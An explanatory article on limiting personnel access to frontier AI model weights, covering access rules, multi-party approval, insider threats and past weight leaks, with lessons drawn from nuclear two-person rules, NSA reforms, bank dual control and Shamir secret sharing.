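# Limiting and authorizing personnel access to frontier model weights

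## What model weights are and how people get access to them

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, converts text into numbers, combines these with its weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve those probabilities. The developer ends up with a set of files containing the weights, and anyone who has these files and enough computing power can run the model.

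The weights of a frontier model, meaning one at least as capable as the best models of its day, may be the developer's most valuable asset and the most dangerous one to lose. A developer that takes this view has to decide who may access the weights, how, with whose approval and for how long. These people are mostly its own engineers and researchers, but they can also include contractors, staff at the cloud companies that house the machines, and outside partners to whom the developer has sent a copy.

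The size of the files is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. Smaller models take up much less space. The programmer Willison noted in *Mixtral of experts* that the French company Mistral released an entire model, Mixtral, as an 87-gigabyte download in December 2023. The American policy research organization RAND (2024) wrote that the frontier models of the time were terabytes in size and expected them to grow substantially.

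The large size of weight files helps the defender modestly. RAND counted it as an advantage because it makes unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent, but two terabytes take only about four and a half hours to transfer over a one-gigabit connection, and they fit on a pocket-sized drive. A thief can also shrink the files first by quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. Going from sixteen bits to four cuts the size to a quarter, with some loss of quality.

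Once a copy of the weights leaves the developer's control, nobody can recall it. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice. The new holder can run the model or copy it again without contacting the developer's servers, so the developer has no way to shut it off. A stolen password stops working once the company changes it, but stolen weights keep working even if the company trains a new model.

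The thief also avoids most of the cost of developing and running the model. RAND cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which a skilled person might infer from the structure of the weights, and the computing power to run the model. In 2024, RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The developer's filters, usage monitoring and account bans run on the developer's systems, so they do not apply to a stolen copy. The copy still tends to refuse dangerous requests, because training put that behavior into the weights, but further training can remove it.

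### Direct and mediated access

Most people who use a model have only mediated access, in which software runs the model and returns a limited result, such as a chatbot's text reply. Direct access is the ability to read the weight files themselves, and so to copy them. RAND observed that most uses of the weights do not require flexible read access to the whole set, so a developer can serve those uses through interfaces that resist copying. How much a developer can limit its own staff to such interfaces depends on what their jobs involve.

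Training engineers work most directly with the weight files. A long training run periodically saves checkpoints so that engineers can restart it after a crash, and each checkpoint contains a complete set of weights. A single project may therefore leave dozens of copies in storage, some of them nearly as good as the final model. Inference engineers, who make the finished model run quickly and cheaply for customers, convert the weights into new formats, quantize them, spread them over many chips and debug faulty output. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model works internally, want to examine individual weights and the intermediate numbers the model computes, and they often want to run experiments that no existing interface supports.

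Infrastructure engineers are easier to overlook. They run the storage, computing clusters and login systems. They seldom need the weights, but an administrator with full control of a storage server can read whatever is on it. Data-center staff handle the physical machines and replace failed drives. They often work for a cloud provider, so the developer neither hires nor manages them. Encrypting the drives addresses much of the risk from these staff, provided they cannot also get the keys.

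### From a label to an access rule

Suppose an invented developer, Larkfield, puts its weights in its highest class of sensitive information. The label has to cover every file that someone could use to run the model: checkpoints, fine-tuned variants (versions the developer has trained further for some purpose), quantized copies and backups. The label alone doesn't change anything for anyone at the company. To turn it into a rule, Larkfield has to list the things a person can do to the weights and decide, for each one, who may do it, for how long, and who approves. Its answers might look like this.

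| Action | What it involves | Who may do it | Who approves | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Sending prompts and reading replies | All employees | Manager, once | Length of employment |
| Fine-tune | Submitting data to a service that trains the model further and keeps the new weights inside | Researchers on a named project | Project lead | 90 days, renewable |
| Run arbitrary code beside the weights | Running one's own programs on machines that have the weights in memory | Named interpretability and inference staff | Team lead and a security officer | One week |
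| Read | Opening the weight files | A short list of named engineers | A second engineer on the list | Four hours |
| Copy | Moving the files to another machine or site | Nobody by hand; a named engineer may start an automated transfer to a listed destination | Two people, one of them from security | One transfer |
| Change the guarding code | Editing the software that enforces all of these rules | The security platform team | Two reviewers other than the author | One change |

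The particular numbers are arbitrary, and another company could reasonably choose others. Querying and fine-tuning are mediated access, while reading and copying are direct. (Even querying carries some risk. RAND's study covers mimicry of the weights alongside theft, and one way to mimic a model is to train another on large numbers of its replies.)

Permission to run arbitrary code can amount to direct access to the weights, depending on how much data can leave the machine. The chips can compute only with weights that are in memory in usable form, so a program running on the same machine can usually read them, whatever permissions Larkfield has set on the stored files. If the network limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second, copying two terabytes of weights takes about 23 days, and somebody has a fair chance of noticing. If the network sets no limit, permission to run code is in effect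 permission to copy the weights. A developer that ignores this may believe that ten people have direct access when the true number is in the hundreds.

The code that guards the weights matters for a similar reason. An engineer who can change the permission-checking software without review can write an exception for one account and then do everything else in the table. An administrator who controls the list of approvers can do the same. Neither needs recorded permission to read the weights, so an accurate count of the people with access has to include both.

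### Least privilege, second approvals and expiring access

Most of the vocabulary for such rules is older than the AI industry. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a standard reference, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), which is a catalogue of controls, each with a short code.

AC-6 is the least privilege control, under which each person gets only the access their job needs, and only while the job needs it. It also covers programs acting on a user's behalf, so an AI coding agent running under an engineer's account is subject to the same limit. Organizations usually break this rule by letting permissions accumulate, as when a researcher gains new access with each project and nobody removes the old permissions. Standing access is access that a person holds continuously, whether or not they use it.

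Multi-party authorization is a technical rule that blocks an action until at least one other authorized person approves it. NIST's version, AC-3(2), dual authorization, is reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* and requires two authorized individuals to approve a command before the mechanism will execute it. NIST leaves each organization to list the commands the rule covers. The table has to come first because a company can't write that list until it has worked out what people can do to its weights. NIST also advises organizations to consider rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion between two people who always approve each other's requests.

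The second approval offers little protection unless the approver sees exactly what will run and the approval applies only to that command. Otherwise an engineer can get approval for a harmless job and submit a different one. NIST treats "two-person control" as another name for dual authorization, but the two-person rule used for nuclear weapons is stricter. It requires two authorized people to be present or act together, so that neither is ever alone with the asset. Under multi-party authorization, an engineer may be alone with the weights once a colleague has approved the request.

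Just-in-time access replaces standing access with temporary access that is granted for a stated purpose and ends automatically after a set time. Suppose a Larkfield inference engineer finds that a newly quantized model produces garbled text, and she suspects one damaged file. She files a request that names the file and the fault. The system checks that she is on the list of eligible engineers and passes the request to a colleague, who approves it. She receives a credential that lets her read only that file, from one secured machine, for four hours. The credential then expires, and a log of what she opened remains. An older, related control, NIST's AC-2(2), calls for systems to automatically remove or disable temporary and emergency accounts after a period the organization sets. It is quoted in SIMP's *NIST 800-53 Rev4*, part of the documentation for a security automation tool.

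The fault might appear at three in the morning, when no approver answers, and leave customers without service. Break-glass access, named after the pane over a fire alarm, is an emergency route past the normal approvals. Using it raises an immediate alert, and somebody reviews the use afterwards. Under NIST's guidance on dual authorization, organizations should weigh the risk of requiring two approvals where public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response. However, a thief can use the emergency route too. The alert and review protect weights less than they protect most assets, since a review the next morning cannot bring back a copy that left during the night. Larkfield would do better to let its emergency route restart servers and load approved models, but not read or copy weights.

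A headcount limit caps the number of people who may hold a given kind of access, even if others have good reasons to need it. RAND attached such caps to its security levels for weights, which run from SL1 (stopping amateurs) to SL5 (stopping the most capable states).

### Kinds of insider

Security specialists use the term "insider threat" more broadly than most people do, to include employees who are deceived as well as those who are disloyal. The difference matters here because a control that works against a disloyal employee may do nothing to stop a deceived one.

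A malicious insider wants to exfiltrate the weights and knows the systems. Least privilege limits what this person can access alone, and requiring a second person's approval means the insider must either recruit an accomplice or lie to a colleague who understands the work. Background checks are mostly meant to find such people before they get access.

A deceived insider helps an attacker without meaning to. An attacker posing as an engineer at a partner company might ask a Larkfield employee to send a checkpoint to a new storage address for an urgent test. If the employee believes the story, he will repeat it sincerely to the approver, who has good reason to trust a colleague. A second approval then helps only if the approver checks the destination independently. Larkfield's rule that transfers can go only to listed destinations would probably help more.

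A coerced insider knows that the act is wrong but does it under a threat, perhaps of harm to relatives abroad or exposure of a debt. Vetting at hiring can miss this entirely, because the pressure may begin years later. Multi-party authorization checks staff but also gives them some protection from coercion, because an employee who cannot copy the weights alone can truthfully say so and is therefore a less useful target for threats.

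An attacker who has an employee's password and a live login session, or who controls the employee's laptop, can use the stolen account to do whatever it permits, even if the employee is trustworthy and does nothing. Expiring access helps a good deal because on an ordinary day the account can't reach anything important, but a patient attacker can wait for an approved request and use the same four hours. Requiring a second person's approval helps unless the attacker also controls the approver's device, since the software would treat the two stolen accounts as two people.

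### LLaMA, Mistral and Linwei Ding

Weights of notable models have leaked at least twice. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model, and offered it to researchers on request instead of releasing it as a public chatbot. On 3 March, about a week after requests began, a torrent of the model appeared on the forum 4chan, as Computing reported in *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. (A torrent is a file-sharing method in which downloaders pass pieces on to one another, so there is no single host to shut down.) Until then only approved researchers and government organizations could get the model, but now anyone could download it, alter it and use it for any purpose, according to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023). Meta had screened applicants, but each approval permanently gave the complete files to people using machines that Meta did not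 run, so in the terms of the Larkfield table it controlled only the first copy.

The Mistral leak followed on about 28 January 2024, when a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the files of an unfamiliar and strikingly capable model on the sharing site Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old Mistral model in quantized form, as VentureBeat reported in *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help an owner trace a leaked file to its source. A watermark cannot prevent or undo a leak, and the files were still online when VentureBeat published its story. Mensch apparently did not ask for their removal, but he left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution." RAND was referring to these two episodes when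 it wrote that one of the most capable models of its time had irreversibly leaked in at least one known case, and arguably two.

Linwei Ding worked inside a frontier developer, as a software engineer at Google. Between about May 2022 and April 2023 he took more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded them to his own computer. Meanwhile he had discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and was setting up another. The pages contained trade secrets about Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training and running large models. They did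 not include model weights.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but let the trade-secret counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one year in prison minus one day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). By 19 October Ding was appealing, and the State Department had sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret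 theft*.

In none of these cases did a lab employee steal frontier weights. LLaMA and the Mistral model leaked through outside recipients, and Ding took trade secrets. In a newer case, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The company had found the device on 30 September, plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI dismissed him and stated that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, as Tucker reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026). The charge is unproven. If it is true, he was targeting conversations, which permissions on weight files cannot protect. RAND made a related point about model architecture, which is small enough for an engineer to memorize and take away, and which far more people need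 to know. Weights are too big to memorize, which is part of what makes limiting access to them practical.

It is hard to judge how reassuring the lack of a known case is, because copying weights leaves the originals in place and a company that discovered a theft might not disclose it. For its study, RAND interviewed 32 experts and counted a method of attack as real even if no one was known to have used it to steal weights. It generally looked for evidence that someone had used the method against other digital systems. Where public evidence was lacking, it accepted testimony from several experts that such attacks had happened or, for a new method, agreement among most of the experts who commented on it that it was likely to work.

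## Nuclear weapons: the two-person rule and personnel screening

The United States military has spent decades keeping its people from misusing nuclear weapons, and it publishes many of the rules. Under the two-person rule, no one may be alone with a weapon, and the military screens people before letting them work near one.

### Qualified pairs and no-lone zones

The U.S. Air Force calls its version the two-person concept. According to its *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), the concept is meant to deny a lone person the chance to do something wrong to a weapon, a weapon system or a critical component, whether through sabotage or an honest mistake, and to detect any attempt. ("Surety" here means safety, security and control together.)

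Under the two-person rule, a commander must authorize both people for the task. Both must be certified as reliable, know the task's safety and security requirements, and have scored at least 80 percent on a closed-book test. They repeat their training every 15 months.

Each person must also be able to quickly detect when the other does something wrong. Suppose a technician opens a panel on a missile and attaches a test instrument to the wrong connector. A cook watching him could not tell whether he was following the manual or damaging the guidance system. A second technician would recognize the error, and the rules require her to stop him at once.

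A no-lone zone is an area where nobody may be alone, because a person there could reach a weapon or a critical component. The Air Force marks the zone at its inner entrance and not on the outside, because a sign there would help an intruder. The sentry at the entrance cannot count as the second person for somebody inside. A visitor or an unqualified repairer may enter only with two qualified escorts who would recognize a wrong act.

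If someone has had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon while alone, anyone who discovers this must report a violation, even if no tampering occurred. Two people may briefly lose sight of each other if neither has such an opportunity. They may also use a lavatory inside the zone, as long as nobody can reach anything sensitive from there.

Two people cannot watch every component around the clock, so the Air Force also permits storage in a vault. Each entrance has two locks, no one person may be able to open both, and motion detectors send alerts to a continuously staffed post elsewhere. Tamper seals protect some equipment between inspections. A two-person team installs them, and other people store and count the unused seals, so an installer cannot easily open a panel and replace its seal unnoticed. Staff may depart from the two-person rule in an emergency that immediately threatens people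 or a weapon's security, but they must report the departure. Exercises do not count as emergencies.

The Department of Energy uses the category Sigma 14 for information about ways of defeating a nuclear weapon's protections. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) bars anyone with access to this information from joining a two-person team that could reach a weapon. Someone who knows how to get around the safeguards would be dangerous next to a weapon, and a partner might not recognize what that person was doing.

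### A Minuteman launch, step by step

Crews for the Minuteman III, the American land-based nuclear missile, work in underground launch control centers miles from the unstaffed silos. A squadron has five centers and fifty missiles, and every center can command all fifty. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) requires two certified officers to be on duty in each center. One may sleep on a quiet shift, but both must be awake and able to detect an unauthorized act if the container of authentication codes is unlocked, the blast door is unsecured, a launch code may have leaked, or almost any outsider is in the room.

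The launch order comes from the President, who has sole authority to use nuclear weapons. It arrives as a coded message, which both officers must authenticate before doing anything else. This guards against forged orders and against one officer misreading or inventing an order.

The crew then sends an enable command, which readies the missiles to accept a launch order. Courier and installation teams deliver the codes and coding devices needed for this. The Air Force does not let any individual or team hold a combination of these items that would reveal how to enable or launch a weapon.

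Next the officers turn their launch keys. According to *Two-man rule*, a short reference article, the keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in the time allowed, so an officer who overpowers his partner still cannot launch.

Two officers in one launch center might agree to launch without an order, but the missiles launch promptly only when two centers send the command. If only one does, the missiles wait on a timer, which the Air Force sets to at least 30 minutes so that other crews can notice the command and cancel it. Any crew that sees signs of an unauthorized launch must begin canceling immediately. If no crew cancels the command, the missiles launch when the timer runs out, which would allow a single center that had survived an attack to launch.

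In normal conditions, when a fault leaves only one center able to monitor and cancel launches, the Air Force removes that center's power to launch. The crew clears its launch codes, and its panel keeps only the code for canceling, so one crew should never be able to start a launch without another crew monitoring it. These safeguards don't restrain the President, since the crews check only whether the order is genuine.

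### The Personnel Reliability Program

The two-person rule depends on both people being reliable, and the military screens them through the Personnel Reliability Program. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) sorts jobs by access and technical knowledge. Missile crews, bomber pilots and warhead technicians have both and hold "critical" positions. Crane operators have access without the technical knowledge, so they hold "controlled" ones. Clerks and cooks without access need no certification, but people who issue keys and lock combinations do, even if they never touch a weapon. Commanders must keep the number of positions to the minimum the mission requires and review the need for them every year, but there is no fixed cap.

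An officer called the certifying official decides on each candidate after a background investigation, a review of medical and personnel records, and an in-person interview. Members also take drug tests, and investigators repeat the background check every five years. Some staff in nuclear command and control face random polygraph examinations. Between these checks, supervisors continue to monitor members, who must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. A newcomer may start on an interim certificate before the investigation is finished, but two people with interim certificates may not work as a pair.

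The certifying official can suspend a member for up to three months at a time, and for a year at most. Suspension suits someone who is taking strong medication or going through a crisis at home, and it is not a finding that the person is unreliable. Permanent removal, or decertification, requires written reasons within 15 working days and a review by a second official.

The grounds for removal include dishonesty, crime, heavy drinking, mental illness that affects judgment, security violations, misuse of computer systems, unpaid debts and unexplained wealth. Most are matters of judgment. For instance, a debt counts for less if it came from a divorce or a medical emergency. A few grounds make removal mandatory, including drug trafficking, loss of a security clearance and any past use of a drug that could cause flashbacks. Removal is also mandatory if the certifying official loses confidence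 in a person, so the official does not have to prove misconduct.

At the end of 2016, the program covered 10,603 people and a parallel scheme covered another 36,464 Air Force security staff, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), an audit for Congress. Between 1975 and 1990, the military decertified roughly 2.5 to 5 percent of the program's members a year. At the program's 2016 size, that would be about 265 to 530 people a year.

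That number is hard to interpret. A high rate could reflect vigilance or poor initial selection, and few of the people removed were likely to be spies. The Energy Department ran a similar program for its nuclear staff. From 1992 to 2000, most people who left it did so for administrative reasons such as retirement. Generally under 5 percent of each year's removals followed conduct that cast doubt on someone's loyalty, trustworthiness or reliability, according to *Personnel Security Assurance Program*. Neither set of figures shows how many thefts the screening prevented. RAND nevertheless used the military program as a model for vetting people who handle weights.

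### How the rules fail

Insiders are the main danger to nuclear material. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), Bunn and Sagan reported that insiders had carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. They suspected insiders in the remaining cases too, where someone had stolen material in bulk without anyone noticing it was gone. Sabotage is also a risk. In one case they describe, someone detonated explosives on the steel lid of a reactor's pressure vessel, apparently to send management a message.

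Managers tend to trust people they like, and they can easily overlook guards as suspects. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which guards committed 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

Some of these cases support the two-person rule directly. *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage* (Bunn and Sagan, 2018) includes the case of Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines. The FBI concluded that he had mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, citing the long hours he had spent alone in his laboratory at night shortly before the mailings. He died before any trial. Requiring a second person in the laboratory would have made such an attack much harder. But partners can also conspire, as two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards did when they assassinated her in 1984.

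Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards can backfire in three ways. He was writing when experts were urging Congress to add guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. First, a single event can defeat all the guards if they share a cause of failure, and each new guard is another possible insider. Second, guards may shirk because each expects the others to do the checking. Third, an organization that feels safer may take more risks, which cancels some or all of the benefit.

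Giving more people access raises the risk of theft, while requiring a second person's agreement lowers it. If each member of a group independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a thief, and any member can steal alone, a group of ten has about a 1 percent chance of including a thief, and a group of a hundred has about a 9.5 percent chance. If stealing takes two members, the group of a hundred has only about a 0.5 percent chance of including at least two thieves, who would still have to find each other.

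The assumption of independence is generous, though. Friends can recruit each other, and one convincing lie can deceive both members of a pair.

In a related reply to Sagan, Matthew Bunn of Harvard observed in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that a larger guard force can post two people at every critical point, whereas a small one may not have enough people to do so. Russia's nuclear weapons guards work under a three-man rule. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated adding guards to a simple security system. Shared failures did make the system backfire. Shirking wasted effort and made the shared failures worse, but the extra risk-taking did not cause backfiring. Because the simulation was built on Sagan's hypotheses, it can show that they are consistent with one another, but not how often real guards behave this way.

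People relied on each other's checks at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota in 2007. On 29 August, crews loaded a B-52 bomber with twelve cruise missiles that were due for retirement and should all have been unarmed. Six still carried nuclear warheads. The people who took the missiles out of storage, those who moved them and those who loaded them all had a duty to check, but none of them caught the error. The bomber's navigator inspected only the missiles under one wing, which were unarmed. The aircraft stood overnight without the guard that nuclear weapons require, then flew to Louisiana. About 36 hours passed before anyone realized the warheads were missing from their bunker.

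Nobody at Minot meant any harm and many people were present, but the two-person rule did not help because the crews did not know they were handling nuclear weapons. An AI developer could make the same mistake with a checkpoint saved under an uninformative name in ordinary storage.

Screening can also become less effective over time. In 2014, after a series of further incidents, two reviews for the Secretary of Defense concluded that the reliability programs had become too complex and burdensome. According to GAO, frequent, intrusive inspections had led units to focus on preparing for the next inspection instead of making sure their people were reliable. The military has since simplified the paperwork, and inspectors now spend less time auditing records and more time asking staff how they would handle particular situations.

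### The NSA after Snowden

The National Security Agency (NSA) tried to apply the nuclear rule to computer files. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing secret documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked for the agency as a system administrator. Administrators can often read whatever is on the machines they run. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that insider threats are "ubiquitous" in high-security organizations, and the article gave Snowden as an example.

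General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told a House committee on 18 June 2013 that the agency was working on a two-person rule for its roughly 1,000 system administrators. A month later Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, compared the new approach to the handling of nuclear weapons, which nobody touches alone. The NSA planned to require two people to enter server rooms or move data onto removable media. In August, Alexander said the agency would cut the number of system administrators by about 90 percent and automate much of their work.

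The Defense Department's inspector general examined the results in an August 2016 report, released in redacted form the following year. The auditors looked at seven of the NSA's reforms, all involving privileged access (the extra powers that administrators and similar users hold). The agency had carried out four at least partly, including two-person controls on data centers and machine rooms. But it had not consistently locked its server racks or fully deployed software to monitor what privileged users did. It also had not effectively reduced the number of privileged users or of people authorized to transfer data between systems, and it could not document how many privileged users it had started with.

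That last finding is the most useful for an AI developer. Without a reliable starting count, neither a company nor anyone else can tell whether it has kept a promise to halve the number of people with access to its weights.

The same month, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, who had been taking secret material home for about twenty years. Investigators seized roughly 50 terabytes of data, equal in size to 25 copies of a two-terabyte model, though not all of it was necessarily classified. Martin kept taking material for three years after Snowden's leaks.

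### From warheads to weights

Part of the NSA's difficulty was that files, unlike warheads, can be stolen by copying, which leaves the original in place. The same is true of model weights, so a count that would reveal a missing warhead wouldn't reveal that weights had been stolen. The nearest equivalent to a broken seal is a log entry showing that someone read the file, and an administrator may be able to delete that entry.

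The second person also sees less when the two-person rule is applied to model weights. A technician beside a missile can watch her partner's hands, but an engineer approving a colleague's request usually sees only a few lines of text, which may start a program thousands of lines long. Even a qualified engineer may miss the one line that sends data somewhere it should not go.

Model weights differ from nuclear weapons most in how often people use them. A missile normally sits unused, and the U.S. Air Force forbids crews to use nuclear weapons for troubleshooting equipment and, with rare exceptions, for training. A developer can't lock its weights away, because its servers load them day and night to answer customers, its researchers train them further, and its engineers often have to run the real model to find a fault. If every one of these uses needed two qualified people, work would stall,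 or reviewers would start approving requests without reading them. Software has to handle routine loading without human involvement, leaving two-person approval for rarer acts such as copying the weights to a new site or changing the code that protects them.

For those acts, a developer could also add a delay modeled on the missile timer. A planned transfer of weights to another data center can usually wait half an hour. The delay has to come before copying starts, and a security team in a different office could have the power to cancel the transfer during that time.

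## Banks and key custodians: dual control and split knowledge

Banks move money all day and can't keep it locked away like warheads, so they have adapted the two-person rule to fast, routine work. The payment-card industry has extended the rule to cryptographic keys, which a thief can copy as easily as model weights.

### Dual control, maker-checker and mandatory leave

Under dual control, two people must act together to reach something valuable. A bank might fit a vault drawer with two locks and give the keys to different employees. Neither employee can then take the contents alone, though the two could steal them together. Dual control works only if no one person can get both keys. An archived manual from the FDIC, the US deposit insurer, includes an examination report on a bank that kept bearer bonds (which belong to whoever holds them) in a dual-lock drawer. Its tellers could readily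 get both keys, so any one of them could have opened the drawer alone. An AI developer makes the same mistake if an administrator who requests access to weights can also reset the approver's password.

Banks use maker-checker approval for payments. One employee, the maker, enters the payment, and a second, the checker, must approve it before the money leaves. This stops a clerk from wiring money to his own account, and it should catch typing errors.

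A clerk might also try to hide a theft afterwards. Separation of duties makes this harder by dividing the steps of a job among several people so that no one person can subvert it. This definition comes from the *PCI SSC Glossary* of the PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for the payment-card industry. If the clerk who sends payments also checks the bank's books against its account statements, he can cover up a missing sum that a colleague would have found.

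Mandatory leave catches frauds that need daily attention. A clerk who pockets one customer's payment can hide the theft by crediting the next customer's payment to the first account, and so on, but the scheme collapses if he misses a few days. After large trading losses from illegal activity, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996) called for employees in posts such as trading and wire transfer to be away for at least two consecutive weeks. The absence must be long enough for pending transactions to clear. The bank must also block the employee's remote access, forbid colleagues to act on the employee's instructions, and have somebody else do the daily work. The Federal Reserve treats that last step as essential because the substitute is likely to notice something odd.

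Mandatory leave would protect weights less than it protects banks, because a thief can copy weights in hours and has no accounts to keep falsifying afterwards. Leave might still expose someone copying them slowly over several weeks, provided a colleague actually takes over the absent engineer's work.

### Citibank's $894 million mistake

In August 2020 Citibank was handling payments on a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. It meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest, but it also used about $894 million of its own money to pay them the outstanding principal, which was not due until 2023, according to Midpage's summary of the later appeal, *In re Citibank August 11* (2022).

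The mistake began with Citibank's awkward loan software, Flexcube. Revlon was exchanging part of the old loan for a new one, and the exchange included interest payments. Flexcube calculated each lender's interest and routed the money, as Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) explains. To make it do so in this case, staff had to enter a repayment of the entire loan and then divert the principal to an internal "wash account" to keep it in the bank.

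Citibank required three people to review such a payment, a procedure it called "six-eye" approval. In February 2021, after a trial, Judge Jesse Furman of the federal court in Manhattan described what each of the three had done.

The maker, a contractor in India, typed the wash account's number into a field labeled PRINCIPAL. The bank's manual required the same entry in two more fields, FRONT and FUND, but he didn't enter it there. The checker, also a contractor, reviewed the entries and saw nothing wrong because he too believed that the PRINCIPAL field was enough. The final approver, a senior Citibank manager in Delaware, believed the same. He received an email with a note that the principal was set to go to the wash account, and replied that it looked good.

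The screen understandably misled them. Lowenstein Sandler's *Citibank’s $900 Million Black Swan*, a law firm's commentary on the ruling, points out that the user had clearly directed "PRINCIPAL" to an internal account. When the checker went to complete the payment, Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, with a prompt to continue, but did not show the amount. He expected the interest to leave, so he clicked yes.

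The three approvals were not independent, because all three people checked the entries against the same wrong understanding of the software. If each had independently had a one-in-ten chance of missing the error, all three would have missed it about one time in a thousand. A fourth reviewer with the same training would probably have approved the payment too. Someone who had never heard of the wash account but could see the total about to leave the bank would have had a better chance of catching the error, because the total was more than a hundred times the intended amount.

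The approval screen for a transfer of weights should show the destination and the number of bytes that will leave, and the system that carries out the transfer should determine both.

Citibank discovered the error the next day and recovered about $385 million. Some lenders refused to return the rest. Furman ruled that they could keep roughly $500 million, in part because they had good reason to believe that such a sophisticated bank would not accidentally send them exactly what they were owed. An appeals court overturned his ruling in 2022.

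### Splitting a key

A cryptographic key is a long random number that locks and unlocks data. Card companies use keys to protect card numbers and PINs, but dual control alone does not protect the keys. If two custodians open a two-lock safe together and read a key from a sheet of paper inside, either of them can later use the key alone.

Split knowledge gives each custodian a component of the key that reveals nothing about the whole. In the payment card industry, the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 SAQ D for Service Providers* (2025) requires both split knowledge and dual control whenever staff handle readable keys by hand. In practice, each custodian enters a component into a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that does cryptographic work, while the other looks away. The module combines the components internally, so neither custodian sees the key.

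The rules also state that cutting a key in two does not count as split knowledge. If the key is 4821 and one custodian gets 48 while the other gets 21, each has only 100 possibilities left to try instead of 10,000.

A better method starts with a random number, say 7350, which goes to the first custodian. The second gets 7571, the number that produces 4821 when the custodians add the two digit by digit and drop any carried tens (7 plus 7 gives 4, 3 plus 5 gives 8, and so on). Each custodian alone still has to consider all 10,000 possible keys. The same method works for real keys, which are much longer.

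Payment card rules also cover the room where staff load keys into devices. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI P2PE v3.1 Standard* requires a badge system that can raise an alarm when one person is alone there for more than 30 seconds. Cameras must cover the door, the safes and the loading equipment, but not the keypads, because the recordings would capture passwords. People with access to the room must not have access to the recordings.

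In September 2026 the council published another standard, on running key operations, which leaves the existing rules in place, according to *PCI KMO v1.0* (2026) by usd, a security consultancy. usd argues that payment breaches seldom result from weak algorithms and more often result from unclear responsibilities, unseparated roles, and key destruction that can't be traced. usd sells advice on these matters, so it has an interest in the claim, but the Citibank case and the shared drawer keys fit it well.

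### Shamir's scheme

If a key has two components and both are necessary, losing either one makes the key unrecoverable. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a scheme that avoids this problem. It gives shares of a secret to *n* people so that any *k* of them can rebuild it, while any smaller group learns nothing about it.

For *k* = 2, the scheme relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while one point does not. Suppose the secret is 7 and three custodians will hold shares. The person setting up the scheme picks a random slope, say 5, which gives the line

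*y* = 7 + 5*x*

The secret is the value of *y* when *x* is 0, and each custodian gets a different point on the line. In ordinary arithmetic a single point would leak something. A custodian who holds the point (1, 12), and who knows the slope isn't negative, could rule out every secret above 12. Shamir's scheme therefore divides each result by a prime number and keeps only the remainder. With the prime 13, the shares are:

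| Custodian | *x* | 7 + 5*x* | Share (remainder after dividing by 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Ben | 2 | 17 | 4 |
| Chloe | 3 | 22 | 9 |

Ana and Chloe can rebuild the secret. Between their points, *x* rises by 2 and the share goes from 12 to 9, a change of −3. Adding 13 turns −3 into 10, and dividing 10 by 2 gives a slope of 5. The secret is one step back from Ana's point, so it is 12 minus 5, which is 7.

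From her share alone, Ana knows only that the secret plus the slope leaves a remainder of 12. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 12, or 1 with a slope of 11, and so on through all 13 possible secrets. Since every slope was equally likely, her share does not make any secret more likely than another.

If three people must combine their shares, a parabola replaces the line, because it takes three points to determine a parabola. In general the shares are points on the curve

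*y* = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*ₖ₋₁*x*ᵏ⁻¹ (remainder after dividing by *p*)
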